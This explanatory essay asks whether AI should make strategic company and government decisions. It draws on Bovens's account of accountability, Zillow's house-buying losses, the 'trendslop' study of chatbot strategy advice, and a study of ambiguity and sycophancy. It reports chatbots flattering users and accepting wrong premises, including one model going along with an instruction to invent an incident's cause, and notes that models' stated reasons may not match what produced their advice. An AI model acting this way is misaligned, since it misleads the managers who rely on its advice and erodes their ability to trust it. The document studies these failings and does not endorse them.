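# Should AI make the big decisions? Company strategy, national economic policy and human accountability

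## The question and the four claims behind the case for human decision

Organisations have let computers make decisions for decades, mostly small ones in large numbers, such as whether a card payment looks fraudulent, how much stock to reorder or whether a borrower is a good risk. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially the chatbots that came into wide use after 2022, has widened the range of questions that leaders can ask a computer. A chief executive can now ask a chatbot whether to enter a market, or a finance minister can ask whether to raise a tax, and either will get a fluent answer with reasons. Many executives, officials and commentators believe that leaders should not let such answers settle the matter.

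The dispute extends to companies that build AI. In November 2026, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea the same month. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and as insisting that AI stay subject to democratic processes.

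### Strategic and routine decisions

A strategic decision is a rare, costly and hard-to-reverse choice about the direction of a firm or a country. A carmaker's board, for example, may have to decide whether to stop developing petrol engines. It faces that choice once, perhaps twice, in the life of the firm, so it has few earlier cases to learn from. The sales figures that might show whether it chose well arrive ten years later, and they also reflect everything else that happened in between. Once the engine designers have left and the plants have new tooling, going back may cost more than the original step. People also disagree about what would count as success, since shareholders look to returns, unions to jobs and the government to emissions. Suppliers, rivals and buyers also react to the announcement, which changes the market conditions on which the board based its forecast.

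Consumer lending is nearly the opposite. A bank decides on thousands of similar applications and learns within a few years who repaid. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes routine decisions as those with clear and consistent criteria, and automating them as a real saving of labour. Machine learning works best under these conditions: many past examples with known outcomes, an agreed objective (the stated goal, with its weights, against which options are scored) and a future that resembles the past. When the world changes so that new cases differ from those a model learned from, specialists call it distribution shift, and a strategic decision can itself cause such a change.

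Rare decisions and high-stakes decisions are not always the same, though public discussion often conflates them. Guy Pearce, a consultant Bonderud interviewed for *AI decision-making* on IBM's website, treats loan approval as fairly low-stakes because a lender can absorb some defaults. Turnley-Jones (2026), in *Human-orchestrated AI*, proposes that firms automate low-consequence decisions, supervise those of material consequence and leave high-consequence ones to people, and he puts credit in the highest category. They differ because Pearce considers the consequences for the bank and Turnley-Jones considers those for the borrower. A rule based on consequences for individuals therefore covers many decisions that are not strategic, and an argument that works for credit scoring may not apply to a merger.

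### Advise, decide, act

How much a leader hands over to AI matters as much as what the decision is about. AI can advise, leaving a person to choose. It can decide, leaving people only to carry out the decision. Or it can act, both making the decision and carrying it out.

The best-known example of advice at the top of a government comes from Sweden. On 3 August 2025 the business newspaper Dagens Industri published an interview in which the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. According to Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, his questions were what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* gives the same quotation and collects the criticism. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned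 of a slippery slope towards overconfidence and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Signe Krantz, of the newspaper Aftonbladet, objected that chatbots tend to write what they calculate the user wants. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy.

Kristersson's own examples partly answer Krantz, since asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution against flattery. But a chatbot will produce an argument against anything on request, so a well-written counter-argument is no evidence that the original plan was wrong. It is less clear how Dignum's objection applies, because nobody voted for the prime minister's human advisers either, and by his account the choice stayed with him.

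In Pearce's example of a lender, AI decides if the program's verdict settles who gets a loan. It makes no difference to the applicant that an employee transfers the money. AI that also acts is usually an agent, a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* distinguishes an agent that may suggest a reply to a customer from one that may send it, because the two pose different problems. It also gives the example of a system that is safe for spotting a discrepancy in an invoice but may be unfit to change the supplier's payment details.

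In practice, the boundary between advising and deciding is blurred. Many organisations rely on human sign-off, a rule that a named person must approve what an AI proposes, which formally keeps the AI an adviser. But people show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, writes that a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an answer provides only "accountability theater". A manager who approves every recommendation has let the AI decide.

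Advice can also narrow a choice before anyone makes it. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI increasingly shapes how leaders frame a problem, and so which options they see. If that is right, a leader who rejects half of a chatbot's suggestions may still be choosing only among options the chatbot supplied.

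### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text a user supplies. During training it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and after each error the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have scored higher. Further training rewards answers that human raters, or programs standing in for them, judge to be good. When an executive asks about expanding into Germany, the program takes in the question and any attached documents and computes a probability for every possible next token. After the words "The best option is to", it might give "acquire" 30 per cent, "partner" 25 and "wait" 5 (the figures are invented). It picks one, typically by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until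 the answer is complete. Recent models often generate a long stretch of working first, and many can run searches or calculations as they go, which makes the answers much better without changing the basic step. That step does not require an estimate of what the firm would earn under each option, though the working may include one. Because of the draw, the same question can produce a different recommendation each time it is asked. SOU (2025), a Swedish government inquiry's paper, describes today's AI as a probabilistic technology whose output is not known in advance.

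### The four claims

The case for keeping strategic decisions with people rests on four claims:

1. People make the models, and the models carry their makers' choices.
2. Models fail in ways that neither makers nor users can reliably foresee.
3. Models lack context that strategy and policy need.
4. A model cannot answer for the result.

Few advocates make all four claims. In *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, a Newsweek opinion piece of 26 October, Yahnite (2026) relies mainly on two of them, that AI lacks context and that it cannot take responsibility. Johnson Pandit Asiama, governor of the Bank of Ghana, made a similar case in a speech that an official delivered for him in Accra on 5 October 2026, saying that AI "is not a substitute for human judgment, institutional responsibility or accountability". The speech was for a workshop on monitoring public projects, and in it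 he welcomed AI for flagging delays and cost overruns (MyJoyOnline, 2026). Reading his remarks as a position on who should set interest rates would be a stretch.

The claim about makers' choices is true almost by definition. Developers select the training text and decide which answers to reward, and the firm that deploys a model adds its own instructions. Turnley-Jones argues that global datasets may represent the languages, informal economies and customer behaviour of emerging markets poorly, so assumptions that look sensible elsewhere go wrong there. Still, business schools and consultancies also shape the people they train, and nobody concludes that their graduates should not run firms. The claim is stronger when applied to many organisations at once. Dobra-Kiel warns that shared models create shared blind spots. If rival firms, or several finance ministries, consult the same two or three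 models, they may all overlook the same thing, and none would notice anything odd from inside its own organisation.

A small example of unforeseen failure also comes from Sweden, where the deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised in August 2025 for using an AI-fabricated quotation in a speech (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025). Vincze cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The count is weak evidence about reliability, since wider use and more diligent reporting would raise it even if the systems were improving. A better argument is that an error rate is less useful for a single decision than for many. Bonderud reports that an IBM-based chatbot at a wealth-management firm answered 92 per cent of queries correctly, though this is the vendor's figure, as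 IBM sells the underlying product. A firm with ten thousand queries can plan for the other 8 per cent, but a board with one question can't tell from the rate whether its answer is wrong, or from the text, since wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones.

Yahnite's evidence that chatbots lack context is an anecdote. The chief executive of a company worth $2 million came to a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation of ZoomInfo, a platform for finding sales leads. Yahnite recommended a competitor, Apollo, as a better fit for the company's budget and needs. She sells sales leadership to small and midsize firms, so she was competing with the chatbot for the work. She does not report how either platform performed, or whether the executive had told the chatbot his budget. The budget question matters because anyone can supply context that was left out of a prompt, and firms are doing so by connecting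 models to their own records. Strategy also depends heavily on context that is not written down anywhere, such as which of two directors will quietly obstruct a merger, and that is much harder to supply.

The fourth claim has a famous slogan, that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. It appears on a page said to come from a 1979 IBM training course, but the evidence for that origin is weak. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers and lost it in a flood in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. The date rests on that one person's word, although an article on IBM's website now credits the line to a 1979 training manual. In the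 same article, IBM answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AI should make management decisions.

### What it takes to be accountable

Judging the slogan requires a definition of accountability. The one that fits best comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later scholarship, including *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, usually breaks the relationship into the same steps of explanation, debate and consequences.

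Bovens insists on the last step, the possibility of sanctions. Even if nobody ever imposes them, that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" because they need not be formal. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced two courts over allegations of nepotism. The publicity ruined her public image and career. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because an organisation can publish everything and still face no particular forum with the power to question it.

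Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies, but his test applies easily to AI. A language model can explain its advice and answer follow-up questions. However, it generates its stated reasons by the same process as the advice, and they may not describe what produced the recommendation. The larger obstacle is imposing consequences. A firm can retrain or withdraw a model, but the model has no office, income or liberty to lose, and withdrawing it does not compensate anyone harmed.

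So the duty to answer has to fall on people. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that the organisation deploying an agent must be accountable for its use, and Yahnite wants a named human owner for every consequential AI-driven initiative. This conclusion is weaker than the IBM page's. It rules out decisions for which no person answers, but it lets a chief executive follow a model's recommendation if she accepts the consequences. That may not be enough if one takes the duty to explain seriously. An owner who can tell a parliament or a board only that the system recommended the policy can be dismissed, but she cannot justify the decision or help them learn why it went wrong. Vincze is right that "system said so" is no defence, so a named owner needs enough understanding and authority to have decided otherwise.

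### The comparison with human leaders

Opponents of this case point out that all of this applies to people too. Upbringing, interests and advisers shape a chief executive. Leaders make errors that nobody saw coming. A new minister knows her department mostly through what officials choose to show her. Leaders' stated reasons are often tidier than their real ones, and many leaders have moved on, sometimes with a generous settlement, before the results of their decisions arrive. They argue that AI should be compared with the particular people who would otherwise decide, not with an ideal decision-maker, and that if the AI does better than those people, keeping it out harms employees and citizens.

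This is a strong argument against the first three claims as they are usually put. Bias, unforeseen error and missing context are matters of degree, so finding them in a model does not show that people would decide better unless someone has also measured the same problems in people's decisions. Strategic decisions rarely allow that comparison. A fair test would give a person and a model the same information, let each choose, and observe both outcomes, but a firm can act on only one choice. Researchers have to rely instead on simulations, forecasts that can be checked later, and well-documented episodes. This evidence also dates quickly, because a failure found in a 2024 model may not occur in its successor.

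Accountability fits the comparison less well. Bovens assesses it from democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives. If accountability matters only because it helps institutions learn and perform better, a sufficiently good AI could in principle make up for its absence. But better decisions can't replace it if it matters because citizens are entitled to control those who govern them and because concentrated power needs a check. Dignum's remark about voting and Amodei's appeal to democratic processes both reflect this second view. This argument is strongest for governments. A private firm's shareholders might well give up control for better returns, though its employees may see it differently.

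The business cases that test these claims are Zillow's house-buying business, chatbots that advise managers, language models used as simulated chief executives and to forecast how new ventures will do, and a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent. The government cases are the dispute of autumn 2026 over replacing the White House's economists, the use of AI in central banks, and the United States tariffs and grant cuts of 2025. The final case, attempts to make AI a minister or a board member, covers both business and government.

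## Zillow's house-buying business, 2018 to 2021

Zillow, based in Seattle, runs the most visited property website in the United States. Since 2006 it has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value, and for years it earned its money from advertising and from referring customers to estate agents. In April 2018, with growth slowing, it announced that it would also buy houses for cash, repair them and resell them. The trade calls this iBuying, short for "instant buying", and Zillow called its version Zillow Offers. Zillow closed the business three and a half years later after heavy losses, which Fortune (2022) blamed on a "trigger-happy algorithm".

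Zillow's algorithm was a valuation model, which estimates home prices from property records and past sales. It was not a language model, so the case is evidence about relying on machine predictions in general and has little bearing on the quality of a chatbot's advice.

People made the strategic decision to enter the business. Richard Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal of $20 billion in revenue within five years from buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. The whole company's revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. These figures come from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which shareholders filed after the collapse. It also puts Zillow Offers at roughly 60 per cent of the company's revenue by the second quarter of 2021. *Zillow's New Strategy*, an analyst's note from 2019, reports a thin margin of 0.6 per cent on each home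 by one measure of profit, against Zillow's stated goal of 2 to 3 per cent.

### How Zillow priced an offer

An owner who wanted to sell asked Zillow for an offer. The model produced a price from facts about the home, its location and market trends, and Zillow's pricing analysts gave their own view. Zillow then subtracted what it expected to spend on renovation and made a final cash offer. If the owner accepted, contractors did the repairs and Zillow put the house back on the market, ideally within weeks, because every month of ownership cost interest and upkeep.

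The model did much of the pricing, but analysts could correct it, and people chose the cities, the number of homes to buy, the target profit and the repairs. In the terms used earlier, the model came close to deciding what to pay for a particular house, while managers decided how much the company would risk on those prices.

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate, Zillow's estimate of a home's value, a median error of 2.65 per cent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 per cent for homes that were not. The second figure is probably the better guide, because Zillow told Fortune that most of the houses it bought were not yet on the market. On a $300,000 house, an error of 7.26 per cent is almost $22,000, while a profit of 3 per cent is $9,000. The analysts' corrections may have made actual offers more accurate than the published estimates, but the business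 had little room for error.

### The collapse

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it sold only 3,032 in the third quarter. On 17 October Bloomberg revealed that the company would stop buying for the rest of the year, and Zillow blamed a shortage of labour and supplies. Two weeks later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), it was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

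The same day, Zillow Group wrote down the value of the homes on its books by about $304 million because, according to its results, it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. For 2021, it reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the division that held Zillow Offers.

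The company also dismissed a quarter of its staff, or 2,000 people according to The Real Deal (2022). It sold off the houses faster and at smaller losses than it had expected, though it still lost about $25,000 on the average home before interest. Zillow's market value fell by more than $32 billion between February and November 2021, from $48.35 billion to $16 billion, according to *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school teaching case (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022). The shares dropped only 32 per cent in the two days around the closure, so much of the decline came earlier.

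### Distribution shift in a housing market

A valuation model learns from past sales how a house's features relate to its price. A buyer who intends to resell needs to predict the price some months ahead, which requires an assumption about where the market is going. When the market turns, past sales become a poor guide to new ones, an example of distribution shift.

Suppose that prices in a city have been rising by 1.5 per cent a month and that Zillow expects to resell a $300,000 house in four months (the figures are invented). If the trend continues, the house will sell for about $318,000. If prices stop rising, it will sell for $300,000, and a buyer who counted on the trend will have overestimated the resale price by 6 per cent and lost the expected profit, even though prices didn't fall.

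Ordinary pricing errors are less dangerous to a large buyer, because overpaying for one house and underpaying for another roughly cancel out. But when the market turns, the errors on every house go in the same direction, so buying ten thousand houses multiplies the loss.

Zillow first had the opposite problem. In early 2021, prices rose faster than its model predicted, so its offers were too low and owners turned them down. In May, the finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that the company was refining its models to catch up. Zillow upgraded the Zestimate that year with a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, partly to make it react faster to current trends. A model that gives more weight to recent months follows a boom more closely but is also more likely to overshoot when the boom ends.

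Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reported a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. The bank concluded that Zillow had overpaid so heavily in some cities that even a mild cooling of the housing market would hurt it. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because homes still on the market include those nobody wanted at Zillow's price. In one case Fortune describes, Zillow bought a house for $350,000, relisted it almost immediately at $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000.

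### Adverse selection

Even in a steady market, with a model that is right on average, a buyer in Zillow's position will tend to overpay. Owners know things about their homes that no database holds, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and they can turn down a price that is too low. The offers they accept are therefore more likely to be too high, a problem known as adverse selection.

If a house is worth $300,000 and the model is equally likely to price it at $285,000, $300,000 or $315,000, the model's average estimate is exactly right. But an owner who knows the true value will refuse $285,000 and accept either of the other prices. The buyer therefore pays $307,500 on average, or 2.5 per cent too much. That alone would cancel the 2 to 3 per cent profit Zillow was aiming for.

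Testing the model on all houses would not reveal this overpayment, because it arises only among the houses the company buys. It also grows with the model's uncertainty. If the three prices were $270,000, $300,000 and $330,000, the average overpayment would double to 5 per cent. The true effect is smaller, because real sellers are less well informed than the one in the example and some will take a low price for a quick and certain sale. A buyer can also protect itself by bidding somewhat below its estimate, though it will then buy fewer houses.

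Zillow's managers reportedly did the reverse and added as much as 7 per cent. Applied to the same example, an addition of 7 per cent has this effect:

| Model's price | Owner's answer | Price plus 7 per cent | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | Refuses | $304,950 | Accepts |
| $300,000 | Accepts | $321,000 | Accepts |
| $315,000 | Accepts | $337,050 | Accepts |
| Average paid | $307,500 | Average paid | $321,000 |

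The company now buys every house instead of two in three. Its purchases rise by 50%, but its total overpayment more than quadruples, from $500,000 to $2.1 million per hundred owners who ask for an offer.

### Did the algorithm do it?

Barton explained the closure in a public statement: "The unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." Shareholders and some employees said instead that managers had overruled the model because it was not buying enough houses.

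By their account, Zillow was well behind its purchase targets in early 2021 and losing ground to its main rival, Opendoor. A senior vice president, Joshua Swift, called the situation "code red". Managers then started a programme that staff knew as Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. They had automatic additions coded into the pricing system, one of which could raise an offer up to 7 per cent above the analysts' suggested price. They also cut the scope of renovations and the rates they paid contractors, since a lower repair estimate left room for a higher offer. Many contractors refused the work, and unrepaired houses piled up.

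A Zillow employee in southern California told Business Insider that the company was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50 to 60 per cent (Inman, 2021). Under adverse selection, a buyer who pays too much should see its acceptance rate rise long before the resale losses appear. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. Others complained about the prices in internal chat channels, and according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the shareholders quote, some were told that the model was working as intended. If so, managers were using the model to justify prices that they had raised themselves.

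Much of this evidence comes from anonymous or former employees and from people who were suing the company. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington set out the allegations in its *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), but the judge was deciding whether investors could sue as a group, not whether the allegations were true. The parties settled before trial. Zillow had told investors at the time that its purchases were growing because of better pricing models and strong demand.

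A rough calculation suggests that the additions could have mattered a great deal. The 7,000 homes that Zillow offered to investors had an average price of about $400,000. If Zillow paid that much for a house after adding the full 7 per cent, the addition was about $26,000, close to the average loss of $25,000. But 7 per cent was the maximum, and the calculation does not show how often Zillow added that much.

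The model was also part of the problem. Managers raised its offers because its forecasts had fallen behind the market, but once they stopped trusting it, they had no better forecast to use. Raising every offer was itself a bet that prices would keep climbing. Most likely, the unreliable model and the growth target made each other's effects worse, because the model's errors gave managers a reason to override it and the override removed whatever caution its prices had contained.

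Human review did not prevent this. The analysts were supposed to catch bad prices, but the additions came after their review, and the staff who noticed the overpayment lacked the authority to stop it. The case gives some support to the claim that models fail in ways their makers do not foresee, but rather less to the idea that keeping people in charge is a remedy.

### The comparison with Opendoor

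Opendoor, the first iBuyer, launched in 2014. It also used pricing algorithms to help make cash offers, and it faced the same market in 2021, but it stayed in the business. The property analyst Mike DelPrete compared the two companies' prices that autumn. In Atlanta, Opendoor was listing homes for 6.5 per cent more than it had paid, while Zillow was listing them for 1.3 per cent more. In Phoenix, Opendoor's margin had also shrunk, but it was still selling houses for more than they had cost.

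Opendoor's survival counts against the view that algorithmic house-buying was bound to fail in 2021. It doesn't show what Opendoor did better, because the company had four more years of experience than Zillow, and its models and its managers' rules may both have been different. Survival is also a weak test of success, since investors can fund a loss-making company for years. Opendoor also faced claims from investors that it had misled them about its pricing algorithm, and a federal judge gave final approval to a $39 million settlement in January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

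### Who answered for the loss

Barton explained the closure to investors, and he and Parker signed the shareholder letter setting out the decision. On 16 November 2021 investors sued Zillow, Barton, Parker and the chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, under securities law rather than for breach of directors' duties to the company. They had to prove that the executives had knowingly or recklessly misled them about how the business was going, but not that buying houses by algorithm was foolish. Zillow's lawyers replied that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out", as quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

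The lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger, testified that he had trusted the Zestimate and did not care how the algorithm worked. The district court let him represent other investors in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2025. The appeals judges wrote that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired". The US Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

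Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reported that the company admitted no wrongdoing, that insurance would cover about $48 million and that a judge still had to approve the deal.

The result is mixed by Bovens's definition of accountability. There was a forum with the power to demand an explanation, and there was a consequence. Because people had set the targets and the additions, investors could also ask what particular executives knew and when. If a program had made those choices alone, it would not have been obvious whose knowledge to ask about. But the two sides took almost five years to reach a settlement, and if the judge approves it, the money will come from Zillow and its insurers, so the company's present shareholders will bear most of the cost. A quarter of the staff lost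 their jobs long before the settlement. Wacksman is now Zillow's chief executive, and in November 2026 Zillow Group (2026) reported a quarterly net loss of $158 million after a charge of $165 million for the settlement.

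## What chatbots advise managers, and what managers do with the advice

Zillow could compare its model's prices with what buyers paid a few months later, but a manager who asks a chatbot whether to compete on price or on quality may never find out whether the advice was good. Researchers have worked around this in two ways. Some ask chatbots to advise invented companies and look for patterns in the recommendations. Others give people an answer that may be wrong and record how they use it.

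### The "trendslop" study

The best-known study of the advice itself appeared in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked language models to settle basic questions of business strategy. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Each time, the model had to choose between two alternatives drawn from one of seven "tensions", where doing more of one thing usually means a firm must do less of the other.

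| Tension | The choice in plain words |
|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Look for new products and markets, or get more out of the present ones |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | Decide at headquarters, or let the divisions decide |
| Short term or long term | Favour results now, or results in some years |
| Competition or collaboration | Fight other firms for the market, or work with them |
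| Radical or incremental | Change a great deal at once, or improve step by step |
| Differentiation or commodification | Sell something distinctive at a higher price, or something standard at a low one |
| Automation or augmentation | Use technology to replace workers, or to help them do their jobs |

The researchers also varied the company (start-up or conglomerate) and the wording of the question (open or asking for pros and cons). The advice mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the models weren't basing it on the company's situation. Levina, who teaches at New York University, writes that the models chose the same trendy strategies "almost uniformly". They recommended differentiation over low cost, augmentation over automation and the long term over the short term. A summary of the study, University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, adds that they favoured the long term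 even where short-term measures might decide whether the firm survived. The models disagreed noticeably on only one choice, with ChatGPT leaning towards exploration and others towards exploiting what the firm already had.

The researchers tried better prompts and richer descriptions of the company, but the recommendation usually stayed the same, and the University of Duisburg-Essen calls the improvement from context modest. This weakens the usual reply to the claim that models lack context, which is that the user can supply whatever is missing, as Yahnite's client could have told his chatbot the budget.

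Competing on low cost is also a respectable strategy. Michael Porter, the Harvard professor whose books still shape how business schools teach strategy, treats cost leadership as one of the basic ways to win a market, and discount supermarkets and budget airlines have grown large by using it. An adviser who almost never recommends it would have served the founders of those companies poorly.

### How training text could produce the pattern

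Romasanta and colleagues trace the preferences to the models' training text. Business articles, blogs and social media posts usually present "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" favourably, and "commodification" and "hierarchy" unfavourably. Since a language model produces likely continuations, it will tend to recommend what such writing usually recommends. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper in the journal Strategy Science, similarly describes language models as pattern generators that are sensitive to how often things occur in their training data, which makes them good at stating the average view and unreliable on tasks that require departing from it.

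A small calculation shows how a model could take account of the context and still give the same answer. Suppose that business writing recommends differentiation nine times as often as low prices, and that the facts about one company fit the low-price strategy three times as well. The facts cut the odds from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1, which is a large change, but differentiation is still the answer three times out of four. The facts would have to favour low prices more than nine times over before the likelier answer changed. (The figures are invented, and a language model does not work through the sum in this form.)

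The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study examined what models recommend, not how they came to recommend it. A direct test would be to train similar models on different collections of business writing and compare their advice. The second stage of training, in which people rate the models' answers, may also contribute. If the raters have read the same business press, they will reward the same recommendations.

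### Do forced choices exaggerate the bias?

A consultant might also fall back on a rule of thumb if she had read only a paragraph about a company and had to answer "differentiation or low cost?" in one word. Counting such answers measures how consistent a preference is, but gives little information about how strong it is. If a model rates differentiation slightly better for 95 companies out of 100, it will choose differentiation 95 times, just as it would if it rated differentiation far better for those companies.

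Two-way choices can also introduce errors. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) tested models on simple two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that an option's position could sway their choice regardless of its content. The effect was strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and much weaker in GPT-4 Turbo. Those models are now old, and a position effect alone would not explain trendslop. If the order of the options varies, a pull towards the first one makes the answers look more mixed, so the underlying preference would be stronger than the counts suggest.

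When the models didn't have to pick one option, they often recommended both, such as being distinctive and cheap. ChatGPT sometimes did this even when the researchers asked for a choice. Forcing a choice therefore did hide the answer that the models would otherwise have given, but that answer is hardly better. Strategy scholars regard such hybrids as risky because a firm that pursues both aims may have no clear priorities, and a manager who wanted help with a hard choice still has to make it.

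*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests that people working with a model may have a similar problem. The researchers ran a randomised trial with 305 MBA students to test how a language model's help affects the way people define a problem, before they look for solutions. The students with AI help produced more alternatives but had less strategic focus. This is some experimental support for Dobra-Kiel's worry that AI affects a decision by framing it, although she feared that leaders would see too few options, and these students produced more.

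The steady preferences in the trendslop study are a bias only if the correct choice differs from case to case. Perhaps most companies should differentiate, since few can have the lowest costs in their market, and perhaps most managers are too short-sighted and need pushing towards the long term. The researchers compare the models to a "freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", and so concede that people have such preferences too. Rogelberg cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue in *The Big Con* that human consultants often sell only an impression of value. Giving the same 15,000 cases to a few hundred consultants would allow a comparison with the chatbots. Until somebody does that, the study is good evidence that chatbot advice is generic but weaker evidence that it is worse than the advice firms already buy.

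Generic advice has another drawback when competitors follow it too. If a chatbot advises every hotel owner in a town to go distinctive and expensive, and they all do, the town ends up short of cheap rooms. The best strategy for any one hotel is then to offer cheap rooms, which the chatbot didn't recommend to any of them.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong premises

The trendslop researchers gave the models clear questions, but real questions are often vague or rest on a mistake. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested how four models from 2025 handled both problems: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

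The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, a third of them strategic, and planted three ambiguities in each. In one, a firm called Sentient Systems has built an AI companion so engaging that its testers are becoming dependent on it. The company's constitution forbids features that create dependency, which contradicts a new investor's demand for the highest possible daily use. The launch also depends on the unstated outcome of a coming summit, and the product must reach "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined. The paper's fourth type of ambiguity is in the wording. For example, "all new and underperforming channels" could mean channels that are both new and underperforming, or channels that are either.

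The models named between 83 and 96 per cent of the planted ambiguities, but random guessing would have scored 75 per cent, because each scenario contained three of the four types and the researchers told the models to name exactly three. The researchers also made the test easier by giving each model definitions and examples of the four types. A stricter measure, derived from the published scores, is how often a model picked the right three. Gemini did so in 26 of the 30 scenarios and DeepSeek in only 15, compared with the seven or eight expected from guessing. The models were weakest on ambiguous language, where GPT-5.1 found 64 per cent of the cases and DeepSeek 55 per cent.

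The researchers also told the models that something was unclear. A manager who has overlooked an ambiguity will not ask the chatbot to look for it. When the researchers gave Gemini the unclear version of the Sentient Systems case and asked only for a decision, it recommended launching with safeguards, partly because of the summit's "likely outcomes", about which it had no information. Three management scholars then answered the clarifying questions, and the researchers ran the case again. Gemini made the same recommendation, but now had facts to support it.

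Across all the scenarios, clearing up the ambiguities raised the score for respecting the stated constraints from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. Some of that gain was inevitable, since a model can hardly respect a constraint that nobody has stated. The score for how practical the advice looked barely changed, so a reader could not have told advice based on guesses from advice based on facts by how concrete the plan was.

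Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave these scores, and the researchers compared them with ratings from 16 practising managers on ten of the answers. The managers were far more generous. Their average score for respecting constraints was 4.66, compared with Claude's 3.20, though they agreed with one another only slightly. Claude may have been too strict, but the managers may also have been too easily satisfied by answers that read well.

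For the test of sycophancy, the researchers took three of the scenarios and built a wrong premise into each:

- a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide would count as broadly adopted once it had 100 users;
- half of a firm's bottle customers had to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed at their full level;
- staff had to invent a cause for an incident in order to meet a client's deadline.

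Four models each responded to three premises, giving 12 answers. In five, the model accepted the premise without question. In one, GPT-5.1 noticed that the bottle target didn't add up but tried to make it work anyway. In the other six, the model objected clearly.

| Model | Planted ambiguities named | Scenarios with all three right (of 30) | Wrong premises accepted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 26 | 1 |
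| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 19 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | 83% | 15 | 3 |

Twelve answers are far too few to rank the models or to estimate how often any of them accepts a bad premise. Some of the premises are also less clearly bad than others, since a target of 100 users may be a cautious first step and bottle sales could hold up if the firm found new customers. The models objected most often to the most blatant premise. Only DeepSeek accepted the order to invent a cause, while three of the four models accepted the unambitious target. If that pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for strategy, where a bad premise is more often a doubtful market forecast than an instruction to commit fraud.

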